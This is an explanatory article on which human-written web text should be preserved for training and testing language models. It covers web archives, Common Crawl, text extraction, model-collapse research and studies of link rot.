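# What human-written web text should be preserved for training and testing future language models

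## What does it mean to preserve web text for language models?

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large number of examples, mostly taken from the public web. Preserving web text for these models means keeping copies of web pages, with a record of where and when each was fetched, so that people can later use the text to train or test models. Libraries and nonprofit groups have copied the web since 1996, mainly for readers and researchers, and model builders now use some of the same copies to build their models. The older copies have become more attractive because they predate public access to chatbots that could write a page on request.

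### From a web page to training text

Preserving web text begins with a crawl, in which a program follows links and collects pages. The program requests each address, and the site's server returns HTML, the code that a browser turns into a readable page. The program stores the HTML with the time it was fetched, and each stored copy of a page is called a capture.

Most web archives store their captures in WARC (Web ARChive) files, a format first specified in 2008 and now an international standard. A WARC file holds the page as the server sent it, along with the headers, which are technical information that the crawler and server exchange. Common Crawl, an American nonprofit that crawls the web and gives the results away, also derives two lighter files from each WARC. According to its *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024), a WAT file contains metadata and links, and a WET file contains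 only the plain text of the page body. A sample record published by Common Crawl lists the address of a hospital's page on emergency services, the capture time (4 December 2013, 15:30:35) and the length (5,765 bytes). Because the crawler recorded the time, the capture shows that the text existed by then, whatever date the site's owner put on the page.

The next step is extraction, in which software strips out the code, menus and advertisements and tries to leave the prose, though it does this crudely. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports about 100 billion tokens per crawl from taking all the text in the HTML, and 45 billion from using Trafilatura, a tool that looks for the main content. Some of the missing 55 billion tokens were surely menus and footers, but we can't tell from the totals alone how much was writing that somebody would have wanted.

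The choice of extraction tool also affects which pages get through the later filters. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) ran three extractors over the same captures, applied identical filtering, and found that different pages survived. Extraction also affects model performance. In a comparison in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), models trained on Common Crawl's ready-made WET text averaged 40.6% on a set of benchmarks, while models trained on text newly extracted with any of three other tools averaged 44.0% to 44.7%. Corpus builders therefore tend to go back to the WARC files, as *FLUX* (2026) did to keep control over extraction and filtering. These differences are also a good reason to preserve the raw capture, which lets people redo every later step with better tools, because the page can't be rebuilt from its stripped text.

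Filtering comes next and removes most of the material. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives figures for nearly every stage. The model's builders started with 104 of Common Crawl's crawls, running to the end of 2024.

| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw collection | 252.6 billion |
| After filters for spam, length, repetition and language (English only) | 38.8 billion |
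| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty contributed to the model. The loss of distinct writing was smaller than that ratio suggests, because many of the discarded documents were copies of text the builders kept.

Last, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, the units a model processes, such as a short common word or a fragment of a longer one. In *Olmo 3*, the 9.7 billion documents totaled 36.5 trillion bytes and about 8.1 trillion tokens, or roughly 4.5 bytes per token. At that rate, the hospital's page would be about 1,300 tokens.

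### Archives, open crawls and training corpora

People use "the archived web" to refer to at least three kinds of collection, and a page preserved in one may be missing from another.

Web archives keep pages so that people can read them as they were. The best known is the Wayback Machine, run by the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library founded in San Francisco in 1996. A reader enters an address, picks a date and sees the page, often with its images and layout. The digital-rights group EFF puts the Wayback Machine's holdings at more than one trillion pages, a count that can include the same address many times. National libraries also run archives, usually of their own country's sites. These archives try to keep successive versions of a page because the changes are part of the record. Most of what they lack is material their crawlers never reached or could not copy.

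Common Crawl began in 2007 to let anyone analyse web data in bulk, rather than to preserve it. Its first engineer chose archival file formats for practical reasons, and Common Crawl (2025) credits that choice with turning the project, unplanned, into an archive of over 300 billion pages across 17 years. The Mozilla Foundation has stressed, in answer to the project's critics, that training AI was not the original purpose either. An open crawl of this kind holds addresses, fetch times and HTML, but mostly not the images and style files needed to display a page properly. It also cuts off files above a size limit, which was 1 MiB (about a million bytes) per capture until March 2025 and has been 5 MiB since, so the end of a very long page may be missing from older crawls.

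A training corpus is the extracted and filtered text on which developers train a model. Preparing it removes layout, links and most duplicates, often along with evidence that the duplicates carried. *Olmo 3* kept only the copy with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-identical documents. That is sensible for a model meant to be current, but it makes it harder to tell how old a text is. If a page stayed almost unchanged from 2016 to 2024, the corpus would keep the 2024 capture and drop the 2016 one, which proves that the text predates ChatGPT by six years.

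Keeping only the newest copy of a page can also erase the record of a correction. Rajiv Pant, a former technology chief at *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*, gives a hypothetical example in *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media's Most Valuable Asset* (2025). A local paper reports that 300 people attended a council hearing, and the next day an editor corrects the figure to 30. An archive can hold both versions. If the editor had changed the figure in place, a corpus that kept only the newest copy would probably contain only the 30. That corpus would be better for teaching a model facts, but it couldn't be used to find out what the paper first reported.

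Making a corpus does not require this loss. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection from German academic websites, started with 1.88 billion captures. It dropped 58% because extraction failed or yielded 300 characters or fewer, then merged exact copies, which left 111 million unique texts. For every text it kept the addresses, the fetch times, the number of captures and links to differing versions from the same address. Apart from this metadata, the collection is as compact as an ordinary deduplicated corpus, and its users can still find out when a text was first captured. However, its extractor was set to leave out readers' comments, so anyone who needs those must return to the captures.

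### Text for training and text for testing

Developers put preserved text to two uses that make different demands on a collector.

Training a language model takes a large amount of text. *Olmo 3* considered a source for the main stage of training only if it could supply enough tokens to affect the model at that scale, and judged small but valuable sources better saved for a later, shorter stage. By that standard, one village newspaper's website would add too little text to be considered for the main stage.

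Testing needs far less text than training, but it has to be text the model has not seen. If the passages or questions in a test were also in the training corpus, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. This is test contamination. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues note in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* that AI developers usually mean this leakage when they say "contamination", although the press also uses the word for the spread of AI-written pages. The two problems are unrelated, so a page that a person wrote in 2009 is still a bad test item if the model trained on it.

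Training and testing also compete for the same pages. Once a text is in an open crawl, any developer may train on it, which makes it less useful as a test. A capture date is also more useful for training than for testing. It gives the latest day the text could have been written, which is what someone building a corpus limited to 2022 needs. A tester needs to know that the text did not exist anywhere when the model's training data closed. A capture from last month cannot establish that, because the page may be a copy of something ten years old.

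### Why people ask the question now

By convention, the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 divides the web written by people from the web written by both people and models. But Pant points out that the Associated Press was already describing its automated corporate-earnings reports in June 2015, so a page published before ChatGPT's release may have had no human author. After the release, anyone could produce fluent text on any subject at almost no cost.

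Robyn Speer's wordfreq, an open dataset of how often words occur in many languages, was an early casualty of generated web text. Speer had built it from large collections of text, including the open web, and announced in 2024 that its data, which runs to 2021, would not be updated. Speer believed generated pages had made it impossible to tell how people were now using words. *Why wordfreq will not be updated* also gives a social reason. Speer writes that gathering text in bulk used to be unobjectionable, but people now assume that the collector is training a generative model, and they guard their work.

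Model builders worry about model collapse, the decline in quality and loss of rare features when developers train models repeatedly on model output. Maurice Chiodo, one of the Cambridge researchers who argue for preserving older data, acknowledges that it is unclear how serious this will be in practice. But in remarks from *The Register* that Landymore quotes in *ChatGPT Has Already Polluted the Internet*, Chiodo argues that if collapse does turn out to matter, cleaning the data afterwards will be "prohibitively expensive, probably impossible". Burden and colleagues also raise a concern about competition, because companies that gathered text before 2022, including the operators of e-mail and messaging services, hold data that newcomers cannot now collect. Pages are still disappearing from the live web, and both arguments would justify keeping old text even if it is fairly unlikely that anyone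 will need it, as long as keeping it is cheap.

### The comparison with steel

Five days after ChatGPT's release, the programmer and artist Kyle McDonald likened data from before 2022 to low-background steel, and the comparison became common. Steelmaking uses large volumes of air, and after the first nuclear tests in 1945 that air carried radioactive particles into the metal. Instruments that measure very faint radiation need shielding that gives off almost none, so laboratories turned to older steel, much of it from warships. Pant gives the example of the battleship USS *Indiana*, part of whose hull became a shielded room in Richland, Washington, for measuring radioactivity inside the human body.

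John Graham-Cumming, a programmer and Cloudflare board member, took the name for a website in March 2023 and described it in a blog post, *Low-background Steel* (2025). The site catalogues sources from before generated content became common, such as a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022 and the out-of-copyright books of Project Gutenberg. It is useful for finding these collections, but others hold them, and the site would not preserve a collection if its holder shut down.

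The comparison with low-background steel fits best where text is used to measure something. Speer wanted to count how people use words, and machine-written pages in the sample add to those counts, much as a radioactive shield adds to a detector's reading. In both cases, a date can also replace an inspection. A plate from a ship launched in 1941 doesn't need to be tested for contamination, and the style of a page captured in 2015 rarely needs to be checked for signs of machine writing.

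The comparison with salvaged steel fits training less well. No tool identifies authorship as dependably as a physicist can measure the radioactivity of steel. Old hull plates are also largely interchangeable, and science needs little of the steel; Swan remarks in *Epochs of contamination* that a single battleship could make a lot of Geiger counters. But ten million hotel reviews cannot replace the only forum in a small language, so a collector of text has to make choices that a salvage crew mostly does not face.

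The steel shortage has also largely passed. Atmospheric testing stopped, the fallout decayed, and ordinary new steel is now good enough for most instruments. Atwell explains in *Why Pre-Nuclear Steel Matters for Ultra-Sensitive Radiation Detectors* that old plate is only one of several options even for sensitive detectors. Generated text, however, does not decay as fallout does, and people are producing more of it every day.

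The most important difference is that text goes out of date. A steel plate from 1941 shields as well today as it did then, but a model trained only on text from before December 2022 would lack four years of events, laws, software and slang, and would fall further behind each year. People also still write without AI, and some of what they write now will be worth keeping. The date of this newer text can't show that a person wrote it, so collectors have to record who wrote it and how while somebody still knows.

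## Will future models still need old human text?

Developers might reasonably stop using old pages, since old text goes out of date and people keep writing more. The usual argument for keeping them is that developers would need older text to restore what models lose when repeatedly trained on generated pages, a problem called model collapse. Experiments support part of this argument, but the case for keeping some kinds of text is stronger than for others.

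### How model collapse works

A model learns from a finite sample of text, which tends to miss rare things. Burden and colleagues give the example of a population in which 1% of people wear red hats and 99% wear blue ones. In a random sample of 20 people, the chance that all wear blue is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. A model that learned from such a sample would write only about blue hats. Its pages would then join the human ones on the web, so perhaps only 0.5% of the hats in the next collection would be red. The chance that a sample of 20 misses them would rise to 0.995²⁰, or about 90%. After enough rounds, no red hats would remain in the text.

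In the other 18% of first samples, at least one person wears red, and the model learns that 5% or more of hats are red. A single round therefore doesn't lower the share on average. Repeated rounds do the damage, because the share can drift up or down but cannot recover from zero. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), which made the problem widely known, proves this for the case where each generation learns only from the output of the one before. The process always ends with a single kind of hat, and the chance that it is red equals the original 1%.

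With 2,000 people instead of 20, the chance of missing red hats falls to about two in a billion. Training corpora contain trillions of tokens, so sampling alone won't remove anything as common as a red hat, but it can remove things that appear only a few times in the whole corpus, such as a street's nickname. Shumailov and colleagues note that errors can also arise because a model is too simple to represent the text accurately or because the training procedure produces a poor fit. They call the loss of rare material early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original.

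Their small experiment on language models used OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a narrower set of text, in this case Wikipedia articles. The model then read each block of 64 tokens in the set and wrote the next 64, producing an artificial set as large as the original. The next generation trained on that set, and the researchers repeated the process through the ninth generation. They scored every generation on real articles by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Fine-tuning on the real articles had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When the researchers kept none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points in later generations. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original at each generation, the models got only slightly worse. In one sample,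 the models were given a passage on medieval church towers. The first model continued it with more about churches, and the ninth generation with a list of jackrabbits by tail color.

Some of that decline came from the way the models produced their text. The experiment used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so discards variety at every step. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) compared six ways of generating text. With beam search, SmolLM2's perplexity rose from 13 to 89 over nine generations. When the same model picked each word at random according to its own probabilities, perplexity rose only from 13.4 to 14.8. Random picking does not reliably prevent the decline, since it led to a much larger rise in an older model, GPT-2, from 29 to 59. But people rarely use beam search for open-ended writing,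 so the original figures probably overstate how fast ordinary generated pages would degrade a model.

### What happens when developers keep the old text

A more basic objection is that the experiment threw away most or all of the original articles at each generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't work like this. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and its third on 15 trillion, presumably adding new text to old. The researchers trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each generation write a new collection of the same size. Error rose over the generations for every model they tried when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they added the new stories to the old ones. The larger quantity of text does not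 explain the difference, because a purely generated collection that grew at the same rate still made the models worse, though more slowly.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this test. The experiment therefore shows the value of keeping the original source, but it provides little evidence about whether that source must be written by people.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the mathematics for linear regression, a far simpler kind of model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Let d be the number of inputs, T the number of examples added in each generation, σ² the variance of the random noise in the examples, and n the number of generations. The expected error, leaving out the noise that no model could predict, is:

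Old data replaced: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

Old data kept: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The first factor in both lines is the error of the first model, which was trained only on real data. Under replacement, each generation adds the same amount of new error to all the earlier error. Under accumulation, the examples from generation i make up only 1/i of the training set, and because the formula measures squared error, their effect shrinks to 1/i². The sum in the second line approaches π²/6, about 1.645, but never exceeds it, so the error would be at most 65% higher than the first model's, no matter how many generations follow. In the intermediate case, where developers discard the old data but generate a larger set each time, the terms shrink only as 1/i, and their sum grows without limit.

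The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Generations | Old data replaced | Old data replaced by ever larger generated sets | Old data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No end | no limit | no limit | 1.645 |

The proof assumes a linear model, inputs that are unrelated to each other and equally spread out, and at least d + 2 examples per generation. *Accumulating Data Avoids Model Collapse* reports the same contrast between replacing and keeping data in three other settings, including the fine-tuning of language models.

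Limiting average error does not prevent all losses, however. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated their test with a model that generates faces, error rose slowly even though they kept the original photographs. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as by gender, but details like glasses and accessories disappeared. It is also unclear how much original text is enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that mixing in a small fixed share of human data does not stop collapse, and that the amount needed is larger than earlier work implied.

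The reply to the collapse argument thus depends on somebody having kept the original data, because every generation of models trains on them. Burden and colleagues warn that newcomers may have no such data. Both regimes also leave out new human writing, which would presumably help too if developers could recognize it.

Preventing model collapse in general doesn't require much new collecting. Common Crawl's older crawls already contain a very large sample of text from before ChatGPT, and keeping several safe copies of them, open to newcomers, would meet most of the need. The mathematics of collapse doesn't justify saving more hotel reviews from 2014, or choosing a forum in a language with few speakers over those reviews.

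### Many models and unlabeled text

The experiments so far trained each model on the output of its own predecessors, but the web contains the output of many different models. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, tested a small version of this situation. They fine-tuned one model on science questions and another on school mathematics problems, and gave both a shared set of books. In each round, the models added new text to a common pool, and both then trained on a mixture of the pool and their original data.

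After 15 rounds of training on equal parts newly generated and original text, the science version of Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) had become better at mathematics. Its loss, another measure of prediction error, fell from 2.0 to 1.4 on the mathematics problems and hardly changed on its own science questions. When the models trained on generated text alone, the mathematics model's loss on mathematics rose from 1.2 to 1.9. So generated text from another model can be useful, at least alongside retained originals. But the benefit may still have come from human writing, since people wrote the mathematics problems and the science model learned from them indirectly, through text the mathematics model generated.

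The exchange also made the models more alike. With the half-and-half mixture, the similarity of their answers to the science questions rose from 0.73 to 0.88, where 1 means identical. When the models exchanged nothing, it fell slightly, to 0.70. These were fine-tuning experiments with two or three models, and all the new text was generated, unlike in a real crawl. Still, they suggest that having a variety of models won't by itself keep their writing varied.

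Developers also face a practical difficulty, because crawled text isn't labeled as human or machine-written. Drayson and colleagues trained a detector to estimate the likelihood that a machine had written each passage, then sampled training passages at random, favoring those that were probably human. This stopped the decline in both GPT-2 and SmolLM2. When the pool held equal amounts of human and generated text, the method even beat training on the human passages alone, so some of the generated passages were useful. The detector was accurate enough for this purpose even though it was right only about 86% of the time on unfamiliar subjects and an unfamiliar model. But the researchers had included original human text in every pool, and a detector can't find human text that has been lost. Both language models were also very small, with 117 million and 360 million parameters.

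### Rewriting and repeating text

Developers add some generated text to a corpus deliberately. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) studied when this helps in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They trained more than 1,000 models, the largest with 3 billion parameters. For the generated text, they used an existing model to rewrite Common Crawl pages as cleaner prose or as questions and answers, and to write textbook chapters from keywords.

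Models trained only on rewritten pages learned no faster than models trained on ordinary pages. But with a large training budget, models trained on one third rewritten and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss five to ten times faster. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%. Training on textbook-style chapters alone gave clearly worse results. A generator with 70 billion parameters produced no better training text than one with 8 billion.

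These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest claims about collapse, such as the statement in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) that even a small proportion of generated data can cause it. Kang and colleagues found no such harm from rewritten pages, although the textbook-style text did show some of the predicted decline. They tested only one round of generation, so their work cannot rule out harm that builds up over many rounds. Rewriting lets developers get more out of the human text they already have, but they still need that text, since two thirds of the best mixture was ordinary web text and every rewritten page started from an existing one.

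Developers can also get more out of a limited supply of text by training on it repeatedly. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found that a token in a second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of a repeated token fell to half after about four to ten passes, with more passes for models trained on more text per parameter. The best number of passes over a fixed corpus was lower for larger models, falling from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Earlier results summarized in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) were similar, with almost no penalty up to four passes and no further gain after about 40. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), models that repeated their text too often fitted it so closely that they became worse at predicting other text.

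Repetition and rewriting matter because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites projections that developers will largely use up the stock of high-quality human text within a few years. Even so, quantity alone is a weak reason to save every old page. The builders of Olmo 3 left about two thirds of their distinct documents out of the final training mix, so they were not short of ordinary English pages. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists scarce kinds of text, including text in languages other than English, medical and mathematical writing, and good code. When a language has little text, good material in another language can make up part of the shortage, according to research described in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*,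 but the rest has to come from people who write the language.

### Capability and coverage

A skeptic could accept all this and still doubt that old web pages will matter much for what models can do. Models have become much better at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, a model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. These steps don't require old web text. Generated text can also help with reasoning. Kang and colleagues report an argument from the developers of Microsoft's Phi-4 that textbook-style text is especially useful for reasoning once ordinary web text brings diminishing returns. If a developer already has trillions of tokens of human text, adding another old forum is unlikely to make a model better at mathematics.

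The skeptic is probably right about reasoning, where a program can check a proof. But a model also needs facts that it can't work out, such as the price of a bus ticket in Leeds in 2004 or the word that people in one valley used for a heel of bread. It can learn these only if somebody wrote them down. Phi-4's developers acknowledged that their approach could leave a model with a weaker grasp of facts and make it more likely to invent them.

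Research on collapse points to the same weakness. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), theoretical work shows that collapse cuts off the rare end of a distribution rather than thinning everything evenly, and language models can stay fluent while getting facts wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that small models trained on a larger model's output often fail on rarely mentioned facts. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites experiments in which vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning became less varied over successive generations. Those experiments concern variety in general, but it is reasonable to infer that dialects would be among the early losses, because most dialects are rare in any sample of the whole web.

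Ordinary test scores may not reveal such losses. Kang and colleagues found that generated text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than Common Crawl, but that Common Crawl's wider vocabulary did not produce better models on their tests. One would expect this from scores that average over common kinds of English, because a word that occurs once in a million pages has almost no effect on the average. A historian or a dialect speaker may still be looking for that word.

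Models can also search for a fact instead of learning it in training, so training on every obscure page matters less. Somebody still has to keep those pages, though, because a search can't find text that no longer exists.

### How the age of text affects a model

Old text also represents its own period in a way that generated text cannot easily replace. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured how much the period matters by training four 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of the same web corpus, each limited to pages collected by the end of 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022. They then fine-tuned the models for five tasks involving news, tweets and scientific papers, and tested them on material from different years.

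Models did best on material from around the time of their training text, and worse on material that was either older or newer. A model from 2019 can't know about COVID-19, and the 2022 model was worse than earlier ones on material from the Obama years. On average, each year between the training text and the test material lowered scores by about 0.4 points, compared with 2.8 points for a year's mismatch in the fine-tuning text. The effect was modest, but it remained even after fine-tuning on text from the right year. A much smaller model, with 20 million parameters, showed no clear effect of this kind.

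Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, have since tested this year by year. For each of three web corpora, they trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of crawls, starting in 2013. They compared each model's loss on a given year's text with the loss of the model trained on that year. The gap was smallest between neighboring years and grew smoothly the further apart the years were. Changes in how people write don't explain the whole gap, because Common Crawl widened its coverage in 2017 and the number of sites in the corpora doubled or tripled. The models for earlier and later years therefore also learned from different parts of the web.

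Both studies found that the penalty was larger for a model trained on earlier text and tested on later text than for the reverse. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) summarizes earlier research showing that increasing model size doesn't solve this problem and that further training on newer text recovers only part of the loss.

Recent crawls prepare a model for the past better than old crawls prepare it for the future, which somewhat weakens the case for old text. One likely reason is that recent crawls still contain many older pages. But text from 2013 still improves a model's handling of 2013, and the tests behind these figures barely cover the rare facts and local usage that newer pages are least likely to repeat. To cover the web's past, future models would need captures from many different years. A single enormous crawl from autumn 2022 would predate ChatGPT, but it would contain only the pages from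 2013 that were still online.

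## How fast does web text disappear, and how much has been saved?

About 38% of the pages that Common Crawl captured in 2013 were no longer on the live web ten years later. Other researchers have found losses from about a tenth to two thirds, depending mainly on which addresses they checked. Many of the missing pages still exist in an archive, so a collector needs to know both how fast pages disappear and which ones disappear without being archived.

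### Link rot and content drift

Link rot means that a web address no longer leads to any page. Researchers measure it by requesting a list of addresses and recording the status code each server returns. Code 200 means success, and code 404 means the server can't find the page. If the site's owner has let the domain name lapse, usually no server responds.

Status codes are not fully reliable, because some servers return code 200 with an error page or the site's home page, which researchers call a soft 404. They can test for this by requesting an address that almost certainly doesn't exist, such as the site's name followed by 16 random characters. When Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, tried this on about 1,500 sites, 13.1% of those that answered reported success. Zhang also checked 4,795 addresses cited as sources in a collection of expert-reviewed answers. Counting only error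 codes, 11.8% were dead, and the share rose to 16.0% with the error pages, unrelated pages and placeholders that came with code 200. A language model sorted the pages, and a closer review of a sample showed that it had rejected some usable ones, so the true share may be a little lower.

The opposite error, counting a readable page as dead, is also common. Servers refused Zhang's simple fetching program for 21.5% of pages, but a full browser got a success code for 43.5% of those pages. A study that treats every refusal as a dead page will therefore miscount some pages.

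Content drift occurs when a web address still works but leads to different text. Estimates of drift vary widely because researchers disagree about how much change should count. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) cites an earlier finding that over 75% of web references in scholarly articles led to content that had changed since it was cited. Zhang used a narrower test, asking whether a page that had supported a particular claim in 2023 still supported it in 2026. Of 1,254 claims, 274 (21.9%) seemed to have lost their support, but in 217 of those cases the response was an error message, a bot check, or a page whose main text hadn't loaded. After Zhang excluded all such responses, 57 of 981 claims (5.8%) had lost their support.

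A collector can protect a text against link rot with a single copy made in time, but needs several captures of the same address to record content drift.

### What the main studies found

The 38% figure comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organization. For *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) drew about 91,000 pages at random from Common Crawl for each year from 2013 to 2023, mostly from the spring crawls. When they checked the pages in October and November 2023, a quarter of the sample was gone. This included 16% of the sample where the rest of the site still worked and 9% where the entire site had disappeared. They counted a page as lost only if its domain name no longer worked or the server returned one of nine error codes. Their estimate is conservative because they counted soft 404s as accessible, although some of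 the nine codes can also signal a temporary fault.

John Bowers, Clare Stanton and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard Law School studied links in *The New York Times*, which gave them the nearly 2.3 million outside links in its online articles from 1996 to mid-2019. *What the ephemerality of the Web means for your hyperlinks*, published in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that a quarter of the deep links, which lead to a particular page rather than a site's home page, no longer worked. The share of broken links was 6% for those from 2018, 43% for 2008 and 72% for 1998.

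The Harvard team also had people read 4,500 of the pages that still loaded. In 13% of cases, the page no longer contained the information the article had referred to. One 2008 article linked to a New York City Council member's page, and the same address now leads to the current member's page. If the 13% applies to all the working links, which make up 75% of the deep links, drift affects another 10% of the deep links (0.13 × 75%), and about 35% no longer lead to what the journalist cited.

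The largest study, *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2024), found the heaviest losses. In 2023, the team from Old Dominion University and the Internet Archive requested 27.3 million addresses that the Wayback Machine had first captured between 1996 and 2021. Only 35.3% still led to a working page. The team counted an address as alive if it redirected to any working page. This counted some deleted pages as alive, because they often redirected to the site's home page.

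### Why the figures differ

The Old Dominion sample includes older addresses, going back to 1996, which explains part of the gap between its 65% and Pew's 25%. But about 60% of its addresses from 2012 to 2021 were also dead, so age can't be the main reason.

When the Internet Archive later applied a broader definition of a dead page, covering every kind of error, to Pew's general sample, the share of dead pages rose only from 25% to 27%. Soft 404s could hide further losses in both studies. *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024), a poster on the Old Dominion work, reports that a preliminary check found no sign that soft 404s had distorted that study's figures.

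The choice of addresses probably explains most of the difference. *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Old Dominion sample was built from an index in which a few popular domains supplied nearly half the entries. The researchers cut those domains back sharply to make room for others, and added home pages to fill out the early years. Small sites therefore carry far more weight than they would in a random sample, and they seem more likely to close. Lapsed or missing domain names alone accounted for 22% of the Old Dominion addresses, while the loss of whole sites accounted for 9% of Pew's pages. Garg, Alam and colleagues doubt that an unbiased collection of web pages can exist, and recommend choosing one's biases and stating them.

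Links that authors choose tend to last longer. In *The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine*, McCown, Chan and colleagues checked 4,387 addresses cited in a journal about digital libraries and estimated that half would fail within about ten years. Librarians presumably cite more stable pages than most people do. None of these percentages measures loss across the whole web, so anyone planning a collection should look for the study whose sample is most like the pages at risk.

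### How the rate of loss changes with time

Pew's 38% can be turned into a half-life, the time in which half the pages disappear. If 62% of pages survive for ten years and the rate of loss is constant, then:

half-life = 10 years × ln(0.5) / ln(0.62) ≈ 14.5 years

Pew found that 38% of its 2013 pages had disappeared, which corresponds to losing about 4.7% of the remaining pages each year. At that rate, only about 2.4% of its newest pages should have been gone, since Common Crawl had captured them in spring 2023, roughly half a year before the check, but 8% were. If 8% of the remaining pages had kept disappearing every six months, the half-life would be just over four years, and 81% of the 2013 pages would have been lost.

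Pew's figures for pages captured in 2023, 2021 and 2013 give a rough idea of how the rate falls.

| Time since capture | Share still accessible | Loss per year in this period |
|---|---|---|
| First half year | 100% to 92% | 15% |
| Half a year to 2.5 years | 92% to 80% | 7% |
| 2.5 to 10.5 years | 80% to 62% | 3% |

A mixture of fragile and durable pages would produce this pattern even if no page became safer as it aged. Suppose 20 of every 100 pages have a half-life of one year and the other 80 have a half-life of 30 years. Then 93 would remain after half a year, 79 after 2.5 years, and 63 after 10.5 years. Those numbers are close to Pew's, though other mixtures would fit about as well. Most of the early losses are fragile pages, and once those are gone, the rest disappear slowly.

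The table compares pages from different years rather than following one group, and it counts time since capture, not since publication. Some pages that Common Crawl captured in 2013 were already ten years old. Other pages appeared and disappeared between crawls, so they never entered the sample. The table therefore probably understates losses soon after publication.

Other evidence points to early losses. Jackson (2015), in *Ten years of the UK web archive*, chose 1,000 addresses at random from each year of the archive and compared the saved text with the live page using text fingerprints, short codes that change only slightly when the text changes slightly. After one year, 20% of the addresses had failed and another 30% led to text that the method could not match with the original. After two years, the combined loss was 60%. A constant rate of 50% a year would have given 75%, and Jackson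 concluded that an average lifetime for web pages is "a little misleading". Jackson warned that the fingerprints may be too sensitive to changes in menus and footers, so the 30% probably includes pages whose main text was still there.

*Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* (2009) describes an older study of randomly chosen pages in which losses leveled off after about 67% of the pages had disappeared in four years. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, found something similar in Common Crawl's records for 2020 to 2025. No single survival rate could explain both how often known domains reappeared and how quickly new ones turned up. A model with a permanent core of about 40% of domains and a changing group around it fitted much better. These results describe which domains the crawler kept finding, which depends on its rules as well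 as on whether the sites survived.

The *New York Times* links do not follow the pattern, because the loss per decade was larger among the older links. Links from 2008 were 39% less likely to work than links from 2018, and links from 1998 were 51% less likely to work than links from 2008. Journalists may avoid linking to the kind of page that disappears within months, or the web of 1998 may have been unusually fragile, or both. Comparing links from different years can't distinguish these explanations.

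Half-lives from the Old Dominion study need particular care because the published survival curve covers only pages that had died by 2023. Among those with enough captures to estimate a lifespan, the median was 2.3 years from first capture (8.8 for home pages and 1.3 for deep links). Garg and colleagues also give half-lives by period: 15 to 20 years for addresses from the 1990s, and six months to three years for those from 2003 to 2021. Newer pages were bound to appear short-lived, because a page from 2015 could enter the calculation only if it had lasted less than about eight years. If the half-life of all pages were two years, about one in six of the addresses first captured between 2012 and 2021 would have worked in 2023. About 40% actually did.

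The difference between home pages and deep links is more convincing, and it matters to collectors because most writing is on deep pages. The Wayback Machine also captured home pages more often and over a longer period. A crawler that visits a site's front page every week and its articles once a year favors the pages that least need archiving.

### How much of the lost text has a copy

The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) used Pew's data to check whether the missing pages survived in an archive, which Pew's researchers had not done. It sorts the 5.4 million addresses in that data, including some gathered from news sites, government sites and Wikipedia, into four categories.

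| Category | Works on the live web | In the Wayback Machine | Share of addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved | Yes | Yes | 56% |
| Rescued | No | Yes | 16% |
| Endangered | Yes | No | 18% |
| Vanished | No | No | about 10% |

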